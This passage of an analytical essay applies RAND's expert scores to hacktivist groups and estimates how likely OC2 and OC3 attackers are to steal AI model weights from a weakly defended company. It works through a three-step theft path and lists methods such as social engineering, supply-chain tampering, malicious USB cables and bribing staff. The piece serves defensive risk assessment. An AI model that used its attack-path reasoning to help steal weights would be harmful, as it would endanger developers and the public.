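| 5 | Over 80% | 0 | 2 |

The chance is for one operation against one victim, which the experts assumed to be an average technology company at SL1. If a method is meant to beat a particular defence, they assumed the victim has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Taking over a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count.

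RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible when it decides which defences a security level needs, but that score can still mean a chance of almost one in five. At OC2, both bribery and a military takeover of the building score 1, although the takeover must be far less likely.

One of the report's examples involves hacktivists who got into the security cameras of the company Verkada in 2021, and in some cases into its customers' internal networks. Nevo and colleagues list this under evading physical access controls, which scores 1 for every tier up to OC3. The case doesn't contradict that score, because the group didn't use the cameras to enter a building. The group apparently got into the cameras with credentials that a misconfigured server had exposed, and using exposed credentials scores 3 even at OC2.

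### What OC3 adds to OC2

From OC2 to OC3, 11 methods rise by two points or more, 17 rise by one, and ten stay the same. One of those ten, exploiting known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, scores 4 at both tiers. Guacamaya mostly got in this way, and on these scores a stronger group would have had little advantage over it. The other nine score 1 at both tiers. Nevo and colleagues count only eight methods that require OC4 or OC5, perhaps because they left out military takeover, which scores 1 even at OC4.

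A one-point rise may mean very little, since 19% scores 1 and 21% scores 2. A rise from 2 to 4 means an increase of 20 to 60 percentage points. The 11 methods with the larger rises therefore show the gap most clearly.

| Method | OC2 | OC3 | Have the hacktivists described earlier done this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using an individual zero-day | 2 | 4 | Yes, Phineas Fisher |
| Expanding access after getting in | 3 | 5 | Yes, Fisher and the Aeroflot attackers |
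| Exploiting flaws in AI software | 2 | 4 | No |
| Tampering with the AI supply chain | 2 | 4 | No |
| Attacking through other services and equipment | 2 | 4 | Reportedly, through Aeroflot's contractor |
| Attacking through outside code in the victim's software | 2 | 4 | No |
| Physically reaching sensitive machines | 1 | 3 | No |
| Leaving infected devices for staff to plug in | 2 | 4 | No |
| Physically reaching staff devices elsewhere | 1 | 3 | No |
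| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 4 | The Cyber Partisans claim to recruit employees |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 4 | No |

#### Software and suppliers

The OC2 score of 2 may understate hacktivists' chances of exploiting flaws in AI software. Nevo and colleagues consider this software less secure than most engineers are used to, and think attacking it may require less hacking skill but more knowledge of machine learning. A volunteer who works with AI models for a living might already have that knowledge.

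An attack through a supplier can reach many victims at once. In 2018 someone added malicious code to a software package, and people downloaded it 8 million times before anyone noticed. But an attacker who wants a particular developer's weights has to find a supplier that the developer uses. The attackers who breached the American retailer Target, for example, got in through its heating and ventilation contractor.

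#### Buildings and people

The equipment for a physical attack is cheap. Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. A hacktivist group would have more trouble finding someone near the developer's offices who is willing to risk arrest. A group with money could hire a local criminal, which may be one reason OC3 scores higher.

The scores for bribery and extortion rise the most, from 1 to 4. An OC3 budget of $1 million could tempt an employee, whereas $10,000 probably wouldn't tempt a well-paid AI researcher. But the bribery score also covers people who help because they agree with the cause. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence employee, through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba for well over a decade. Nevo and colleagues point out that an attacker can pretend to share an employee's beliefs,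 for instance that AI progress should slow down. A hacktivist group may sincerely hold those beliefs, so a score of 1 could be too low for a small group.

For extortion, by contrast, the OC3 score of 4 is probably too high for most hacktivists. The scores reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method as well as whether it would work. A criminal gang may be willing to threaten a researcher's family, but a group that wants public sympathy has good reason not to.

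The experts' views varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks, such as zero-days and expanding access. They disagreed widely about suppliers, physical access and human sources, and mostly agreed that the AI-specific scores were very uncertain. Nine of the 11 methods are in these less certain categories, although the experts disagreed less about OC1 to OC3 than about the top two tiers.

### A theft in three steps

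Suppose a group tricks an employee into giving up a password (social engineering), uses that account to gain wider access, and then finds a less protected copy of the weights. Multiplying the midpoints of the three steps' probability ranges gives a rough chance that the whole path succeeds.

| Step | OC2 score | OC2 midpoint | OC3 score | OC3 midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 4 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.9 |
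| Expanding access | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| All three steps | | about 0.11 | | about 0.41 |

Using the midpoints, the OC3 group is nearly four times as likely to succeed as the OC2 group. Using the bottom and top of each range instead gives a probability of success of 0.05 to 0.19 for OC2 and 0.26 to 0.60 for OC3, so the results don't overlap.

Getting in, the first step, contributes least to the difference because small groups are already good at it. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, used social engineering and similar methods to access sensitive information at companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nevo and colleagues also mention a phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication for $400 a month, which an OC2 group could easily afford. An OC3 group's advantage comes more from what it does after getting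 in.

RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If ten OC2 groups each tried this path independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.105)^10, or about 0.67. With five attempts it would be about 0.43, slightly higher than for a single OC3 attempt, so by this calculation several weak groups could be as dangerous as one strong group.

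The calculation makes several assumptions that don't hold, so none of these figures is the risk to a frontier developer. Some corrections lower the estimate and others raise it.

### Corrections that lower the estimate

#### Better defences than SL1

The assumed victim has much weaker security than a frontier developer should have. At SL1, employees may log in with a password and a texted code, the security team may be one person, and nothing requires the company to keep every copy of the weights on a server. Hardware security keys would make the first step harder, and keeping the weights in only a few guarded places could make the third step impossible.

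RAND doesn't give scores for better-defended victims, but suppose that stronger defences lowered every score on the path by one point. The OC2 group's chance of success would fall from 0.11 to 0.015, and the OC3 group's from 0.41 to 0.15. The OC3 group would then be about ten times as likely to succeed as the OC2 group, instead of about four times.

The right size for this correction depends on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and some developers have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that calls for security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for certain risks. But the policy adopts the goals of the RAND levels, not the specific measures, so someone assessing this path would still need to check whether the developer requires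 hardware keys and controls every copy.

#### Attempts that fail together

Ten attacks on the same developer aren't independent, because if the developer has no badly protected copy of the weights, every group following this path will fail.

Suppose the 0.3 for the last step is the chance that such a copy exists, and that any group that gets far enough will find it. Each group has a 0.35 chance of completing the first two steps, so at least one of ten groups will almost certainly get that far. But the chance of a theft can't exceed 0.3, whereas it would be 0.67 if the attempts were independent. An early failure that alerts the defenders would lower the chance further.

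Assuming independence is more reasonable when ten groups attack ten different companies. In that case, 0.67 is the chance that at least one company has its weights stolen, and each company's risk is still 0.11.

#### The best attacker in the tier

Each score describes the tier's best attacker for that method, so the best OC3 attacker may change from one step to the next. A gang might be best at phishing, while an employee might know where researchers keep spare copies. The product of their scores describes an attacker with both strengths, who may not exist.

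The Aeroflot attackers' operation fits only the lower part of OC3, so their chance of success on this path is probably between 0.11 and 0.41, even against an SL1 victim.

#### Getting the weights out

The path ends when the group finds the copy of the model, so it omits the step of getting the files out of the network. This step may be easy at an SL1 company, since the SL1 benchmark doesn't limit how much data leaves the network. At a developer with strict output limits, it could be the hardest step, and omitting it makes the estimate too high.

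### Corrections that raise the estimate

#### Counting the same obstacle twice

Multiplying probabilities works if each one is the chance of a step succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models a cyberattack this way. Each of RAND's scores, however, already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that the scored attack depends on. The 0.3 for finding a less secure copy should therefore reflect the difficulty of getting into the network, and multiplying it by the probabilities for the first two steps counts that difficulty again.

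If the experts fully allowed for the earlier steps, the last score alone would be the estimate. The OC2 chance would then be 0.3 instead of 0.11, and the OC3 chance 0.5 instead of 0.41. That would make the OC3 chance less than twice the OC2 chance, rather than nearly four times. It isn't clear how consistently the experts allowed for the earlier steps, so the right figures for this path could be anywhere between the two sets.

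*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids a similar problem by leaving out a separate step for evading defences, because its other steps already account for it. According to the paper, some of its estimates of how many attacks a group can carry out could easily be wrong by a factor of about three. An error that large in the OC2 or OC3 figure could remove most of the gap between them.

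#### Other ways to reach the weights

A group that fails at one step can try another method. If it can also look for weights left exposed by a configuration mistake, which scores 2 at OC2, it has two ways to complete the last step, each with a 0.3 chance of working. If those chances are independent, at least one method works 51% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole path rises from 0.11 to 0.18. Adding exposed credentials as a second way in instead would raise the chance from 0.11 to only 0.13, because getting in was already the easiest step.

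There are many other combinations, so the overall chance of theft must be higher than the chance for any one path. This fits Nevo and colleagues' view that SL1 provides reliable security only against "the most trivial attackers".

#### Newer AI tools

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, before AI models could carry out long simulated intrusions. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 methods, including social engineering, as likely to change very rapidly. Expanding access wasn't among them, though AISI's simulations test that part of an attack most directly.

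If AI tools let an OC2 group do the first two steps as well as OC3 groups could in 2024, its chance of succeeding on the path would rise from 0.11 to 0.24. The last step would then limit the group more than its lack of skill, because that step depends on whether a spare copy exists, which AI tools can't change. Defenders have AI tools too, so the real increase could be smaller.

### Weighing the corrections

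The 0.11 for an OC2 group is probably too low for an ordinary SL1 company, because accounting for the double counting, the other routes and the newer tools would raise it. It is probably much too high for a developer that has actually put the SL3 measures in place, because those measures are meant to stop even OC3 groups.

The public record can't yet confirm either judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If there had been ten serious, independent OC2 attempts, each with a 0.105 chance of success, there would still be a 33% chance that all of them failed. With 30 attempts, that chance would fall to about 4%, and the 0.105 estimate would be hard to defend. But nobody outside the developers knows how many serious attempts there have been, and the developers may have missed some.
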